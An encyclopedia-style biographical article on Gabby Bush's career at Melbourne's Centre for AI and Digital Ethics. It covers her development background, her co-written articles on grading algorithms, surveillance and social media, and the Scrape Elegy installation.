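# Gabby Bush: Career and Work at Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics

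## Education, United Nations work and roles at the University of Melbourne

Gabby Bush is a digital ethics researcher and program manager from Aotearoa New Zealand who worked at the University of Melbourne's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics (CAIDE) from 2020 to 2023. Before that, Bush ran a government digitisation project in Samoa for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). CAIDE hired Bush to coordinate events and outreach, but Bush also wrote for the public, worked on submissions to government and made art as research.

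Digital ethics is the study of what is right and fair in the design and use of digital technology. Two of its subjects, automated decision-making and algorithmic bias, recur in Bush's work. The first is the use of software to make, or largely settle, decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a welfare payment. The second is systematic unfairness to some people in a computer system's output. The two often occur together. For example, lending software that learned from past approvals may keep refusing the kind of applicant the lender used to refuse, without anyone intending it. *Our Vision*, CAIDE's statement of purpose, contrasts gains in efficiency with the risks of "biased, poor-quality, or unscrutinised decisions".

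Jeannie Paterson, a specialist in contract and consumer law, and Tim Miller, a computer scientist, started CAIDE in 2020 and co-directed it. Alan Finkel, then Australia's chief scientist, gave the launch speech, *AI on my device, not in the cloud*, dated 30 March 2020. The centre drew on four faculties (law, engineering, arts and science) and opened as governments were turning to digital tools against COVID-19. In the University of Melbourne's public announcement, *New centre to address AI and digital ethics*, Paterson said, "It is not enough to talk about fairness and accountability in the abstract." She gave the COVID-19 tools as a current example, with obvious health benefits and obvious threats to privacy and autonomy.

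According to CAIDE's *Annual Report 2020*, the centre's research in its first year included a project on AI and gender bias, a comparison of privacy law in Australia and India, and a study that asked airline pilots about digital assistants in the cockpit. Teaching began with one undergraduate subject, AI, Ethics and the Law, which 168 students took. The centre also won $20,000 to build teaching tools, including short programs that let students with no computing background see how bias works in code. By 2024 CAIDE was teaching 712 students a year.

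### Before CAIDE

An archived CAIDE staff page gives the fullest account of Bush's education. It lists a bachelor's degree with honours in politics and religious studies, and a master's degree. The master's appears as "Development Studies" in the line of qualifications and as "International Development" in the paragraph below it. These are probably two names for one degree.

It is unclear which university awarded Bush's master's degree. The master's is listed first, then the honours degree, followed by "Te Herenga Waka / Victoria University Wellington" in brackets. Read strictly, the brackets apply only to the honours degree. They may well apply to the master's too, since no other university is named, but that is a guess. In the 2020 report, CAIDE credited Bush with "postgraduate qualifications in International Development and Religious Studies", which fits if the honours year counts as postgraduate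 study. No graduation years are public.

Bush worked for the UN on digitisation and e-governance, the use of digital systems to run public administration and deliver public services. CAIDE's staff page places this work in "the Pacific Islands". According to the 2020 report, Bush ran the eGovernance and Digitisation project for UNDP Samoa. Neither biography names another country, gives dates or describes what the project built. After Samoa, Bush moved to Canberra to work on partnerships and engagement at the consulting firm ThinkPlace, with a focus on technology projects, and then moved to Melbourne. The Samoan project therefore came before 2020.

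CAIDE's profiles of Bush do not explain the move from government digitisation to digital ethics, so what follows is inference. A government that puts its registers and services online has to decide what data to hold about people, who may see it, and what happens to a person whose record is wrong or who cannot get online. Those are questions of digital ethics, even if nobody on the project calls them that. Development projects are further complicated because a foreign donor or an international agency often pays for a system that local officials and citizens then have to live with.

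CAIDE's staff page gives some support for this reading. It credits Bush with knowledge of bilateral aid (from one government to another) and multilateral aid (through bodies such as the UN), especially for digital technology projects, and lists "technology for development" among the subjects on which the centre offered advice. Bush's time in Samoa plausibly gave them a practical sense of how public technology projects run, which the Viet Nam project described below needed. It would be too much to say that it also gave them their later views on surveillance or algorithms.

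### Project officer, then program manager

Bush's starting date at CAIDE is not public, but it must have been early. On 26 April 2020, less than a month after the date on Finkel's speech, the university's online magazine *Pursuit* published an article on virtual workplaces by Bush, Paterson, Miller and Adam Lodders. Lodders, the academic and research programs manager, had come from data policy work in the Victorian state government. These four ran the centre in its first year, alongside a group of research fellows in the computing school.

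Bush was then a project officer. CAIDE described the job as coordinating "daily activities, events, outreach and engagement", and added that she had written several pieces for *Pursuit*. Paterson and Miller wrote in the same report that the centre's operation and impact would not have been possible without Lodders and Bush. Directors do thank their staff in annual reports, so this is limited evidence of her contribution. Still, the job was substantial. CAIDE had planned its first year before the pandemic and had to move it online, but still drew more than 1,500 event registrations.

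By the end of 2021 Bush was program manager, according to CAIDE's *End of Year Report 2021*. The change probably came during that year, because the 2020 report still lists Bush as "Project Officer" and seems to have been completed after 12 February 2021. It describes in the past tense a summer school for doctoral students and early-career researchers that finished on that date. Bush's author page at *Pursuit* still gives the older title.

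Lodders had left by then. It is unclear whether Bush took over any of that work, because CAIDE also had a research manager in 2021, the disability and technology researcher Yvette Maker. Maker resigned to join the University of Tasmania, and Tyne Sumner, a literary scholar who had been developing subjects for the centre, finished a contract the same year. The remaining core team was Bush, the two directors and Michael Wildenauer, a former technology executive who also developed subjects. Event registrations passed 3,000, in a year with four lockdowns. Melbourne Law School's *From education to precision use, AI Centre eyes next five years* describes this early period as one of "foundation-building", through research across disciplines and public education, and much of that work was organisational, which was Bush's job.

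Several of the projects that name Bush were policy submissions, which are written responses to a government or international body that has asked for views before it acts. In 2020 CAIDE made three to Australian government inquiries. Lodders led two, on a national AI action plan and on the Privacy Act, and Bush led the third, on mapping Australia's capabilities in AI and autonomous systems. In 2021 Bush and the legal scholars Megan Prictor and Mark Taylor wrote to the Digital Transformation Agency about proposed digital identity legislation. Of Bush's Melbourne work before the Viet Nam project, this is the most closely related to the Samoan work, because a government that moves its services online needs a way for people to prove who they are.

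Another submission that year, which Bush wrote with Maker, Paterson and three others, went to the UN's special rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities for a report on AI and disability. The effect of these submissions is hard to judge. CAIDE stated that the 2021 submissions were cited in the papers that followed, but gave figures only for the Privacy Act submission, which the Attorney-General's discussion paper quoted three times and cited 37 times. Bush was not listed as a contributor to that submission.

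Bush also worked with the centre's interns, undergraduates who spent a day a week there for credit. Mariam Nadeem, the first of them in 2021, co-wrote a *Pursuit* article with Bush, Paterson and the information systems researcher Dana McKay on Facebook's removal of news in Australia. Three later interns, Carmelina Contarino, Liam Harding and Lucy Wiseman, learned to write grant proposals by drafting a real one, on technology that monitors employees for their safety and wellbeing. The subject is a good one for digital ethics because software that an employer installs to protect staff also lets the employer watch them. The law school funded the project, Mind Your Business, with $8,372, and Bush then joined its research team with Paterson, Miller, Harding and Simon Coghlan.

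Coghlan, a moral philosopher and qualified veterinarian, regularly collaborated with Bush, including on work about care robots for older people. Miller's field is explainable AI, which aims to make the reasons for a system's outputs understandable to people. Miller and Bush wrote about decision algorithms with Henrietta Lyons, a doctoral student working on explanations of AI decisions. Bush also published a 2021 journal article with Paterson and Miller, "Transparency to contest differential pricing", on charging different customers different prices. Kobi Leins, who co-wrote an article with Bush on emergency surveillance, had also come to CAIDE from international organisations, having managed programs for the United Nations and the Red Cross before turning to research on law and technology.

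To advertise AI, Ethics and the Law, the team recorded short videos about films, books and television. Bush used the science-fiction story *Altered Carbon* to ask whether people are creating a digitally equitable world. In late 2021, Bush spoke with Coghlan, Paterson and Sumner at a forum on consent run by the university's Ian Potter art museum. By then, Bush and the curator Vanessa Bartlett had helped to found AAIDE, CAIDE's research group on art.

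### Legal advice in Viet Nam

The largest project that connects Bush's two careers is Building Resilient Legal Advice for Cyber and Critical Technologies in Viet Nam. It ran for two years, funded by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade through a program for cooperation on cyber and critical technology. According to an undated funding announcement by CAIDE, the project aimed to improve Vietnamese lawyers' ability to give ethical and legal advice on new technologies, in support of "safe, resilient, democratic and human rights-based approaches".

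The Viet Nam project focused on lawyers because they often have to say whether a ministry or company may adopt an AI system, and on what terms. CAIDE was already studying this in Australia through a four-year research program on law and emerging technology, which the Menzies Foundation had funded since 2021. In the program's March 2024 report, Fahimeh Abedi, Miller and Atif Ahmad found that Australian lawyers were ill-equipped for the task. They lacked skills, worked too little with technologists and held outdated ideas of their own role, while requests for advice on new technology kept growing. The Viet Nam project grew out of this research into a problem that Australia had not yet solved.

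CAIDE planned to strengthen networks among Vietnamese lawyers, create partnerships with business, government and universities, and design courses that local partners could continue teaching on their own. This last step matters most in development work, where training often stops when the visiting trainers leave and the grant ends. Bush probably knew this problem from Samoa, though there is no public record of who designed this part of the project.

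The main evidence of Bush's part is a photograph in CAIDE's brochure *Demystifying AI and Digital Ethics* (2024), which shows the centre's team with partners from the Ministry of Justice, the Hanoi Law School and the Viet Nam National University. The caption names Bush, Paterson, Miller and Abedi, CAIDE's research fellow on law and emerging technology. It also names Nguyen Van Cuong, director of the ministry's Institute of Legal Science; Duong Thien Huong, deputy director of the ministry's international cooperation department; Nhung Nguyen Thi; and Dao Ba Minh. The caption is undated and does not describe anyone's role. CAIDE listed grants and projects among Bush's duties, and a program manager would normally handle a grant's planning, partners and reporting, but the details of her work on this project are missing.

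CAIDE's *2024 Annual Report* gives a clearer account of the later stages. In early June 2024, a delegation from the Ministry of Justice came to Melbourne for a three-day workshop for people who had emerged as experts during the project. They started with generative AI, the principles of responsible AI and data protection law. On the second day they compared Singapore's frameworks for checking AI systems with the European Union's AI law, and on the third they covered deepfakes, online harms and the teaching of digital ethics. At the ministry's request, they also met lawyers from two large Australian firms, who talked about using AI at work.

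The delegates were most interested in the "AI value chain", a model that divides the making and use of an AI system into stages and places companies and countries along them. The model has a practical use for regulators, because a country that mostly buys AI systems made elsewhere has little control over how developers train them but can still set rules for the organisations that use them. Bush had left the program manager's post by the time of this visit, and CAIDE does not name Bush anywhere in its report for that year.

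### After 2023

Bush's time as program manager ended in 2023. CAIDE gave no reason in its public reports, and the month is unknown. In the July 2024 brochure (version 1.5), CAIDE still listed Bush on the steering committee of its art research group, with "Digital Ethics" as their field. The entry may have been out of date, so it is weak evidence that Bush was still active in the group. It is the last dated record of Bush having a role at the centre.

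By June 2026, CAIDE's staff list, *People*, no longer included Bush or Miller, and few of the original team remained. Paterson was sole director, with Coghlan and the computer scientist Marc Cheong, another of the first research fellows, as deputies. Nadeem and Contarino, two of the 2021 interns, were research associates. No later post for Bush has been found, at Melbourne or elsewhere.

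## Articles on algorithms, surveillance and social media companies

Bush's author page at Pursuit lists nine articles, published between about May 2020 and February 2022. It omits an April 2020 article on virtual workplaces that the University of Melbourne lists elsewhere. Bush was project officer when the first of the nine came out and program manager by the last. Every known byline includes at least one co-author, so the arguments are shared, and readers cannot tell who contributed which point. The articles are short and mostly respond to current news. It would be unfair to judge them as journal papers, but several make claims specific enough to check.

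### Exam grades

In 2020 the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of COVID-19. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had to produce grades without them. For each subject, it asked schools for the grade each student would probably have got and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest.

Teachers tend to predict generously, so for most classes Ofqual kept their ranking of students but set aside their predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade a class should get from the school's results in that subject over the previous three years, adjusting for whether the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned those grades in order of rank. Results for small groups vary too much from year to year for this method to work, so Ofqual used the teachers' predictions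 in classes of about five or fewer and gave them partial weight in classes of up to about fifteen.

For example, suppose a school has 20 chemistry students who did about as well in earlier exams as the students before them. If the school's recent chemistry results were 10 per cent B, 40 per cent C, 30 per cent D and 20 per cent E, the model allows the class two Bs, eight Cs, six Ds and four Es.

| Place in the ranking | Teacher's prediction | Grade from the model |
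|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A | B |
| 3–7 | B | C |
| 8–10 | C | C |
| 11–14 | C | D |
| 15–16 | D | D |
| 17–18 | D | E |
| 19–20 | E | E |

Thirteen of the 20 students drop a grade. The top two cannot get an A, however good they are, because nobody at the school got one in the past three years. In a class of four, the same two students would have kept their As.

When the results came out on 13 August, about 39 per cent of A-level grades in England were lower than teachers had predicted. Students protested in the streets, and four days later the government dropped the model and gave students the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's.

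In *Data isn't neutral and neither are decision algorithms* (15 September 2020), Bush, Lyons and Miller used the episode to argue against treating past data as a neutral guide to people. Schools draw their students from the surrounding area, so a school's past results partly reflect the class and race of the people who live there. A model that uses those results to predict new ones penalises strong students at weak schools. It also misses individual circumstances, such as a bad day at a practice test or a late burst of study.

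As evidence, Bush and colleagues pointed out that top grades rose by 4.7 per cent at private schools and by only 2 per cent at government-funded ones. That gap probably owes more to class sizes than to school histories. Private schools teach more small classes, so more of their students kept their teachers' generous predictions. Bush and colleagues did not mention the small-class rule, though it would have supported their argument. Ofqual adopted the rule for a sound statistical reason, and it still favoured richer schools.

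The second part of their case is that somebody has to be accountable for what an algorithm decides, and the people affected need a way to contest it, as they would a parking fine. Ofqual knew that some students would be unhappy, yet it quickly revoked the guidance it had published on appeals. Students did not know whether they could challenge the algorithm itself, their ranking or their school's history. A university could also give away a student's place before a successful appeal restored the grade. This argument about accountability is the best in the article, and it would hold even for a much more accurate model.

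The third part, on human judgement, is weaker. Bush and colleagues objected that the algorithm was the "sole decision-maker" and wanted teachers to have a say in judging how their students were progressing. But teachers had supplied the rankings that determined who got the better grades within a class. And once the government accepted the teachers' predictions, the share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent. Students whose teachers had predicted cautiously were at a disadvantage. Some check across schools was necessary, and the algorithm was meant to provide it. Bush and colleagues wanted to combine algorithms with people, but they did not address the problem Ofqual faced, which was how to decide a grade when the teacher's prediction and the model's result differ.

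Australia's Robodebt scheme was a worse case. The government calculated welfare recipients' debts by averaging their yearly income across fortnights, and demanded repayments from many who owed nothing. After a royal commission reported on the scheme, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) argued in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, much as the exams article had, that even a simple automated system carries the biases of the people and policies behind it. Robodebt also complicates the argument about appeals, because a right to contest a decision is of little use if the person has to prove the computer wrong. Recipients could dispute a debt, but they often had to find old payslips to do so.

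Bush's writing on schools is about grading and, in a later article, monitoring. None of the nine articles deals with AI as a teaching tool.

### Surveillance

The earliest of the nine, *The privacy paradox: Why we let ourselves be monitored*, is about digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Its exact date and full byline have not been found. It probably appeared in May 2020 with Paterson as a co-author, because on 23 May The New Daily (2020) recommended a recent piece by her on the same subject. The privacy paradox is the gap between how much people say they care about their personal data and how little they do to protect it. The article presents using digital assistants as trading privacy for convenience, and gives readers simple steps to limit what the devices can learn about them.

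Research at Oxford on Alexa users suggests that people may not follow advice like this even if they know how. According to Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment*, most had received the device as a gift or a free extra, and only a minority unplugged or deactivated it when they were not using it. Wadham College's *"It's not her fault!" Trusting Alexa, Not Amazon* describes how they worried about Amazon but thought of Alexa as somehow separate from the company. Some were simply resigned, and a list of settings does little to change such attitudes.

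Companies can also remove privacy settings. In 2025 Amazon withdrew an option that had let some device owners keep their voice recordings off its servers, a move that Daniel Angus of the Australian research centre ADM+S called "diabolical". In *The AI pretenders* (2022), Paterson, Maker and colleagues had already shifted some of the burden to designers, suggesting that a clunkier assistant might remind users that they were dealing with a machine. Design changes like this seem a better starting point than settings a company can withdraw.

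In *When tools for a health emergency become tools of oppression* (Pursuit, 8 June 2020), Bush and Leins argued that an emergency gives a government a good reason to collect data on where people go and whom they meet. The government promises that this is temporary, but it still has the data and equipment when the next crisis comes. If that crisis is a wave of protests, the government can use emergency powers to change the rules quickly and can trace a crowd with the same techniques it used to trace an infection.

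Bush and Leins's main example was Minnesota, where people were protesting against the killing of George Floyd. The state's public safety commissioner, John Harrington, had compared background checks on arrested protesters to contact tracing. There were also reports that Minneapolis police had tried facial recognition, and an unarmed Predator drone had circled over the crowds. The example shows how easily an official could use the reassuring language of public health to describe police work. It does not show police taking over a health tool, because Harrington was drawing an analogy, Bush and Leins did not report that police had obtained any health data, and drones and facial recognition predate the pandemic.

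Better evidence came from Australia a year later, when police in Western Australia obtained records from the state's QR check-in app for criminal investigations. People had to use the app when they entered shops and cafes. The state then passed a law to stop police from using the records this way. Global Voices Advox's *Policing the pandemic* (2022) described the reverse, in which police drones and existing CCTV cameras were used to enforce COVID-19 rules in parks and other public places.

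Bush and Leins accepted emergency surveillance if it was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and had a sunset clause, meaning a legal end date. They credited the Australian government with being open about COVIDSafe, its contact-tracing app, which had such a clause. The government shut the app down in 2022, so emergency surveillance can end when the law requires it. Bush and Leins also blamed distrust of government for the app's slow uptake, at around six million downloads, but distrust was probably only part of the reason. Paterson told The New Daily that some people had old phones or none, some could not install the app, and many did not feel at risk.

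Bush had become more willing to see benefits in monitoring by the time of "Surveillance: What is it good for?", written with Coghlan, Paterson and Miller. The article survives as an Open Forum reprint titled *Surveillance nation*. The original probably dates from between September 2021 and February 2022, since it refers to a study of exam supervision that Coghlan (2021) published with Miller and Paterson on 31 August. By then, lockdowns had brought into homes software that measured employees' productivity and programs that used facial detection to flag suspicious behaviour in exams.

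The four writers held that monitoring can be justified by the good it does if the organisation is fair and acts in good faith. In their examples, an employer that wants to know how crowded a building is should ask whether it can find out without identifying anyone. Software that checks for hard hats on a building site may be acceptable if the workers know about it and the employer does not use it to single people out. A university considering exam software should ask whether its staff understand how the AI works, whether students with poor internet connections will suffer, and what precedent it is setting. Sometimes it should use something else. But a blanket ban would ignore that remote exams could be life-changing for a disabled student who cannot easily get to campus.

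These are sensible questions, but the organisation that wants to do the monitoring is also the one answering them. The article asks employers to inform their staff, which is much less than letting them refuse. In November 2021, in an article Bush did not co-write, Coghlan, Paterson and colleagues (2021) went further and said that students cannot give informed consent to exam software unless they have an alternative, such as sitting the exam in person. An employee whose job depends on accepting the software is in a similar position. The worry about precedent was also reasonable. *We've tried to keep the beast on a leash* (Selwyn and Cumbo, 2024) examines how laptop monitoring software had become part of everyday routine at an Australian secondary school.

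In 2025 the office of Victoria's information commissioner found that the University of Melbourne had broken privacy law by using Wi-Fi location data to identify students at a sit-in the year before. The university had collected the data to run a network and then used it on protesters, which is very close to what Bush and Leins had warned about, though in this case there was no emergency. The university's *Consultation Draft Surveillance Policy* now counts the monitoring of computers and networks as surveillance, along with cameras and sound recording. The student union (UMSU, 2026) objected that the draft exempts data gathered incidentally through teaching, attendance monitoring and academic integrity systems, unless the university later uses it to investigate suspected misconduct. Under that wording, students might not learn that the data counted as surveillance until they were under suspicion.

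### Social media companies

On 18 February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia in response to a bill that would make Facebook and Google pay news publishers. Nadeem, Bush, McKay and Paterson published *Australia vs Facebook* (2021) the same day. *Australia vs Facebook* argued that the dispute was about advertising revenue, although it appeared to be about news.

They compared the platforms to shopping malls, which let people in for free and sell advertisers the chance to catch their attention. Facebook and Google can charge advertisers well because they collect data from their own free services and from trackers on other websites, then use it to predict which advertisement will work on whom. A law that takes a share of the revenue or limits the data therefore threatens the whole business. The costs to the public are less obvious than a missing news feed. Advertisers pass their expenses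 on to customers, and the same data lets sellers charge people different prices or steer them towards different products. They gave the example of travel websites that charged iPhone users more because they supposedly had more money.

Advertising revenue explains why Facebook cared about the bill, but not quite why it blocked news. If news keeps people on Facebook and supplies data about them, removing it costs Facebook money. An essay in the magazine Overland explained the blackout better, arguing that Facebook would do almost anything to avoid regulation and was willing to sacrifice the Australian market as a warning. The two explanations are compatible if Facebook was protecting its revenue worldwide and not just in Australia. Facebook restored news within about ten days, after the government agreed to soften the bill. In 2024 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would not renew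 its payments to Australian publishers.

The Gist's *Demanding Attention* criticised the law itself, describing it as a transfer of income from the new advertising giants back to the old media owners, including Rupert Murdoch. The Treasurer's stated aims, quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 48, 2020–21*, were fair competition and payment for original news, neither of which would reduce tracking. Nadeem and her co-authors seem to have understood this, because they treated the law as one part of a larger package and instead recommended stronger data rights, protection from predatory advertising and an ombudsman for data disputes. They also described an Australian proposal to match advertisements to the page a person is viewing instead of to the person.

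They correctly predicted more disruption for the platforms in Australia. In December 2025 the country banned under-16s from the main social media services, with fines of up to A$50 million for companies that do not comply, as Bairstow explains in *Australia’s Social Media Ban as Foreign Policy*. But the companies can still sell everyone else's attention as before.

On 27 January 2021, three weeks before the Facebook article, Bush had explained the companies' behaviour quite differently. In *Trump, nipples and the hypocrisy of the social media giants*, Bush, Cheong, Leins and Coghlan (2021) asked why Twitter and Facebook had tolerated Donald Trump's rule-breaking for four years while routinely removing or hiding posts by women, LGBTQ+ people and sex workers. Facebook and Instagram treated women's nipples, but not men's, as inappropriate, and made exceptions for breastfeeding and mastectomy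 scars only in 2014, under pressure.

They answered that too few kinds of people write the rules. They cited a Melbourne study of authors' names in computer science, in which publications featuring men outnumbered those featuring women by five to one. They argued that if women and marginalised groups helped design the guidelines, the rules would be fairer and the companies would enforce them more consistently.

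This is plausible for the nipple rule and much less so for Trump. Computer science researchers do not write Facebook's guidelines, and a more diverse policy team would still have had to tell its bosses to ban a sitting president. Money would explain a good deal, because a president who picks fights keeps people looking at the site and many advertisers do not want to appear beside nudity. Bush and colleagues do not mention advertising, which is odd given what Bush co-wrote three weeks later. Bush later returned to social media in the artwork *Scrape Elegy*.

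The complaint about nudity gained support in early 2023, when the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, told the company to re-examine its policy, according to The Conversation's *Nipple ban on Instagram and Facebook reveals how bizarre our attitude is*. Because that pressure came from a review body rather than a change in Meta's staff, outside review may be at least as useful as the remedy that Bush and colleagues proposed.

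### Robots, pilots and Blade Runner

The other three articles are about machines that stand in for people. *What do pilots think of having more AI in the cockpit?* (Mattioli, Trippas and colleagues, 25 June 2021) drew on interviews with pilots. Bush is the last of its seven authors, after Sarah Gosper, Fraser Allison, Harriette Richards and Cynthia Sear. The pilots liked the idea of a voice assistant that watched the weather, but wanted to know who would have access to its logs, and Mattioli and colleagues concluded that pilots should help design such systems. Developers have at least begun to test them with pilots, and 21 commercial pilots tried an AI assistant in a European trial in autumn 2025, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. Writing in Pursuit on 28 July 2021, Coghlan and Bush accepted that robots might comfort some older people as well as lift and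 feed them, but insisted that nobody should have to accept a robot carer. They also worried that care homes might keep the robots after a pandemic, which repeats the argument about emergency surveillance.

The Blade Runner article, dated 21 February 2022, is the last of the nine. In *Technodystopia*, Alex Paterson, Bush and Jeannie Paterson used the film to ask whether a machine should have to disclose that it is a machine. They thought humanoid robots were unlikely in the foreseeable future and considered hidden decision-making algorithms a more pressing concern. ChatGPT came out nine months later, and their question about chatbots has held up much better than their forecast. Two days after the article appeared, CAIDE and two partners screened the film, followed by a discussion of the film, AI and how art can foreshadow what technology will do.

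## Art as research: Scrape Elegy and the Art, AI and Digital Ethics group

In the Blade Runner article, Bush and the Patersons used a film to explain an ethical problem. Bush also helped make an artwork about an ethical problem through Art, AI and Digital Ethics (AAIDE), CAIDE's research group on art. In 2021 the group launched a yearly seed fund with a blog post and a workshop for 25 artists, curators, academics and people from industry. Participants could form teams and apply for funding. AAIDE funded two projects that year. One was on the ethics of collecting biometric data (measurements of people's bodies) in immersive musical performances, and the other was on trust, standing stones and swarms of robots.

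Most of the steering committee worked in the arts. Bartlett curated exhibitions about technology and wellbeing, Sumner wrote about surveillance in literature, Jasmin Pfefferkorn studied museums, and Emilie Sunde was writing a doctoral thesis on photography and AI images. The committee also included Kristal Spreadborough, who worked on music and research data, the composer Monica Lim and the artist Willoh Weiland. Bush was the only member who came from international development.

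The group argued in the University of Melbourne's *Art, AI and Digital Ethics* that artists should have a say in AI ethics because they can take a technology out of its usual setting so that people feel what is at stake in it. It also complained that universities praise art because it "makes people think" while treating the skill behind it as secondary. That complaint is fair, but AAIDE still has to show what an artwork can reveal about a technology that a survey or a legal analysis would not. The group conceded that the value of aesthetic experience is hard to put into words, and it asked whether artists can reuse data and hardware without repeating the ethical problems built into them. Both difficulties apply to *Scrape Elegy*, which Bush helped to make.

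### Making the work

*Scrape Elegy* is an installation in a pink toilet cubicle, where a synthetic voice reads visitors their own Instagram captions. Science Gallery Melbourne showed it in Swarm, an exhibition about collective behaviour that closed on 3 December 2022. The gallery belongs to an international network and, according to the University of Melbourne's *SWARM*, aims to inspire young adults through art and science.

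The idea for Scrape Elegy is older than AAIDE. Leins, Cheong and the design researcher Niels Wouters contributed to a proposal in 2020, and CAIDE took the idea to Weiland, who had run an experimental arts organisation. Lim composed the music. Misha Mikho, a law and science student, wrote the software while also working on teaching tools about algorithmic bias for the subject AI, Ethics and the Law. Lauren Steller designed the cubicle and Will Loft's studio built it. The credits also list Sullivan Patten, a DJ and producer, as voice artist, although a computer voice reads the captions.

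Bush's share of the work is less clear. The University of Melbourne's *Scrape Elegy* names Bush first among the four people who conducted the research, with Weiland, Lim and Mikho, but gives only Bush's job title at CAIDE. Like the rest of the team, Bush supplied an Instagram account for testing. Bush also wrote about the work for *Pursuit* and was first author of a journal article on it. As a program manager, Bush probably organised much of the project too, but no published account confirms this.

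The "scrape" in the title is data scraping, the automatic collection of information from web pages or apps. A program requests each page much as a browser would and saves selected parts of it. Visitors to Science Gallery Melbourne's *Scrape Elegy* were told that companies commonly scrape user information to analyse it and sell it on. Scraping also supplies text and images for training AI models. Academics scrape because platforms have restricted the official ways of getting data as that data has become more valuable. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) links this change to generative AI.

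The university calls *Scrape Elegy* practice-based research, in which making a work is the method of inquiry. Linda Candy and Ernest Edmonds, who study creative practice, define it as "an original investigation undertaken in order to gain new knowledge", partly through practice and its results. They warn against treating practice and research as the same thing. By their definition, a good installation does not count as research until someone sets out what the makers learned in a form that others can examine.

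Bush and Lim did this for *Scrape Elegy* in *Your Digital Graveyard*, an article in the Journal for Artistic Research. Its issue number and date have not been found, but it cites a source from 2024, so it must have come out at least a year after the exhibition closed.

### Inside the cubicle

A screen on the outer wall shows "Vacant" or "Occupied", like the lock on a public toilet. A second screen explains what will happen, asks for the visitor's consent and then asks for their Instagram username. If the account is private, one of the work's Instagram accounts sends a follow request, which the visitor has to accept before the software can read anything.

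The software then collects the captions. It always uses the first post and the most recent one, and picks the others at random. It sends the chosen text to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which converts it to speech. The visitor goes in, sits on the toilet and listens to the voice through a speaker overhead, accompanied by Lim's music. The toilet has no plumbing. Its bowl holds the wiring for the screens and lights, so the team had to seal it shut.

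The recital lasts a little over five minutes and covers dozens of posts, according to Broadsheet's *This Intimate Melbourne Artwork Airs the Skeletons in Your Digital Closet* (2022). The voice reads them all in the same uninterested tone. It also reads out emojis, so a row of hearts under a holiday photo can become "two hearts" repeated six times.

The team chose Instagram because it was popular with the gallery's main audience of 16- to 25-year-olds, but some visitors had no account. For them the team made a stand-in account. They asked their own followers for the most "cringe" internet language they could think of and wrote generic posts from the replies. The stand-in was also a backup in case the servers failed or Instagram shut down the project's accounts. People who heard it got the joke about how everyone writes online, but they missed the main experience, which depends on the words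 being their own.

The decision to use sound came from reversing Instagram's conventions. *The sound of your internet history* (Bush, Jefferies and Weiland, 2022) explains that Instagram is a platform for images, so the work uses captions and turns that text into audio. People post for an audience, so the visitor listens alone. An elegy is a mourning poem, and Weiland wanted to hear what happened to very ordinary sentences in such a formal and melodramatic setting. Sound also has a practical advantage, because people can scroll past an embarrassing old post in half a second but have to wait for a voice to finish.

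Bush and Lim also drew on the art historian Claire Bishop's writing about delegated performance, in which an artist gets other people to perform the work. In *Scrape Elegy*, the visitor unknowingly wrote the script years earlier and is the only audience. Many people look at Instagram on the toilet, and Bush and Lim also compared the work's toilet to Maurizio Cattelan's *America* (2016), a working solid-gold toilet that the Guggenheim Museum in New York let visitors use.

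### What the makers learned

The team worked in five stages, which Bush and Lim list in the part of their article headed *Methodology and Methods*:

1. They explored the platforms and what was technically possible.
2. They wrote the algorithm.
3. They designed the audio and connected it to the algorithm.
4. They designed and built the cubicle.
5. They put everything together and simplified the visitor's route through it.

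In practice the stages overlapped. Delays in scraping forced changes to the audio, and changes to the audio sometimes meant rewriting the algorithm. The toilet, the work's most striking feature, came late in the process, when Steller joined.

The team members were their own first research subjects. They scraped their Instagram accounts, turned the captions into speech, played the results to one another and then repeated the process. They kept using Instagram as usual, so later versions included new posts. Each member considered how the recordings affected them emotionally and whether listening changed their view of social media. Near the end, they played the audio to friends, who commented on its length and emotional effect.

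Under the heading *Social Media*, Bush and Lim report as their main finding that the captions felt "hollow" when heard alone. A caption under a photo of someone they loved conveyed almost nothing of the relationship. The team knew from the start that social media can hold communities together and help protest movements organise, but little of that came through in the recordings. They concluded that who people are and how they belong to a community amount to much more than what they post.

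This is believable as a report of how a few people felt, but it is weak evidence about anyone else. The team had designed the work to make Instagram sound strange, and Bush and Lim do not say how many friends they asked or what the friends answered. The method may also have produced the result. People write captions to go with pictures, for readers who often know the person in them, so the captions are bound to sound thin when a machine reads them without the pictures.

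Visitors seem to have reacted in more varied ways. Tilly Boleyn, who led the exhibition's curatorial team, told Broadsheet that some came out delighted and teary about things they had forgotten, while others were horrified at how much people put online. The first group evidently didn't find their captions hollow. But this is one curator's impression, and neither she nor Bush and Lim reported surveying visitors or measuring their reactions in any other way. Asking visitors a few questions at the exit and again a month later would have shown whether anyone changed what they posted.

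The dullness of the captions led Bush and Lim to argue that people stop noticing that large companies are monitoring them because pet videos and photos of dinner look harmless. They said an artist can interrupt this habit by presenting the dull material as art. They may be right, but a visitor could just as easily conclude that posts this boring are not worth protecting.

Bush and colleagues asked whether the internet "really, truly, disgustingly" knows its users, and whether AI could recreate a person from their data, as some technology enthusiasts suggest. *Scrape Elegy* mocks that idea well but is a limited test of it, because the software reads only captions, while Instagram's owner also has records of what people look at and for how long. Bush and colleagues accepted that the collection of data on what people read, click and buy deserves serious attention, but distinguished it from knowing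 them. The distinction is sound but not very reassuring, because an advertiser can predict what people will buy without understanding them. This was the point of the article on Facebook that Bush co-wrote in 2021.

### Scraping to criticise scraping

Bush and Lim acknowledge that *Scrape Elegy* draws attention to the ethics of scraping "by using the very same technology". Their defence has to be that they use it differently. The visitor agrees first and hears the result in private, and the gallery promised that nobody would sell the data. In *Scrapism*, the artist and programmer Lavigne (2023) makes a more general case for scraping as an artistic and political practice, pointing to a basic tension between the openness of the web and the interests of the private companies that profit from it.

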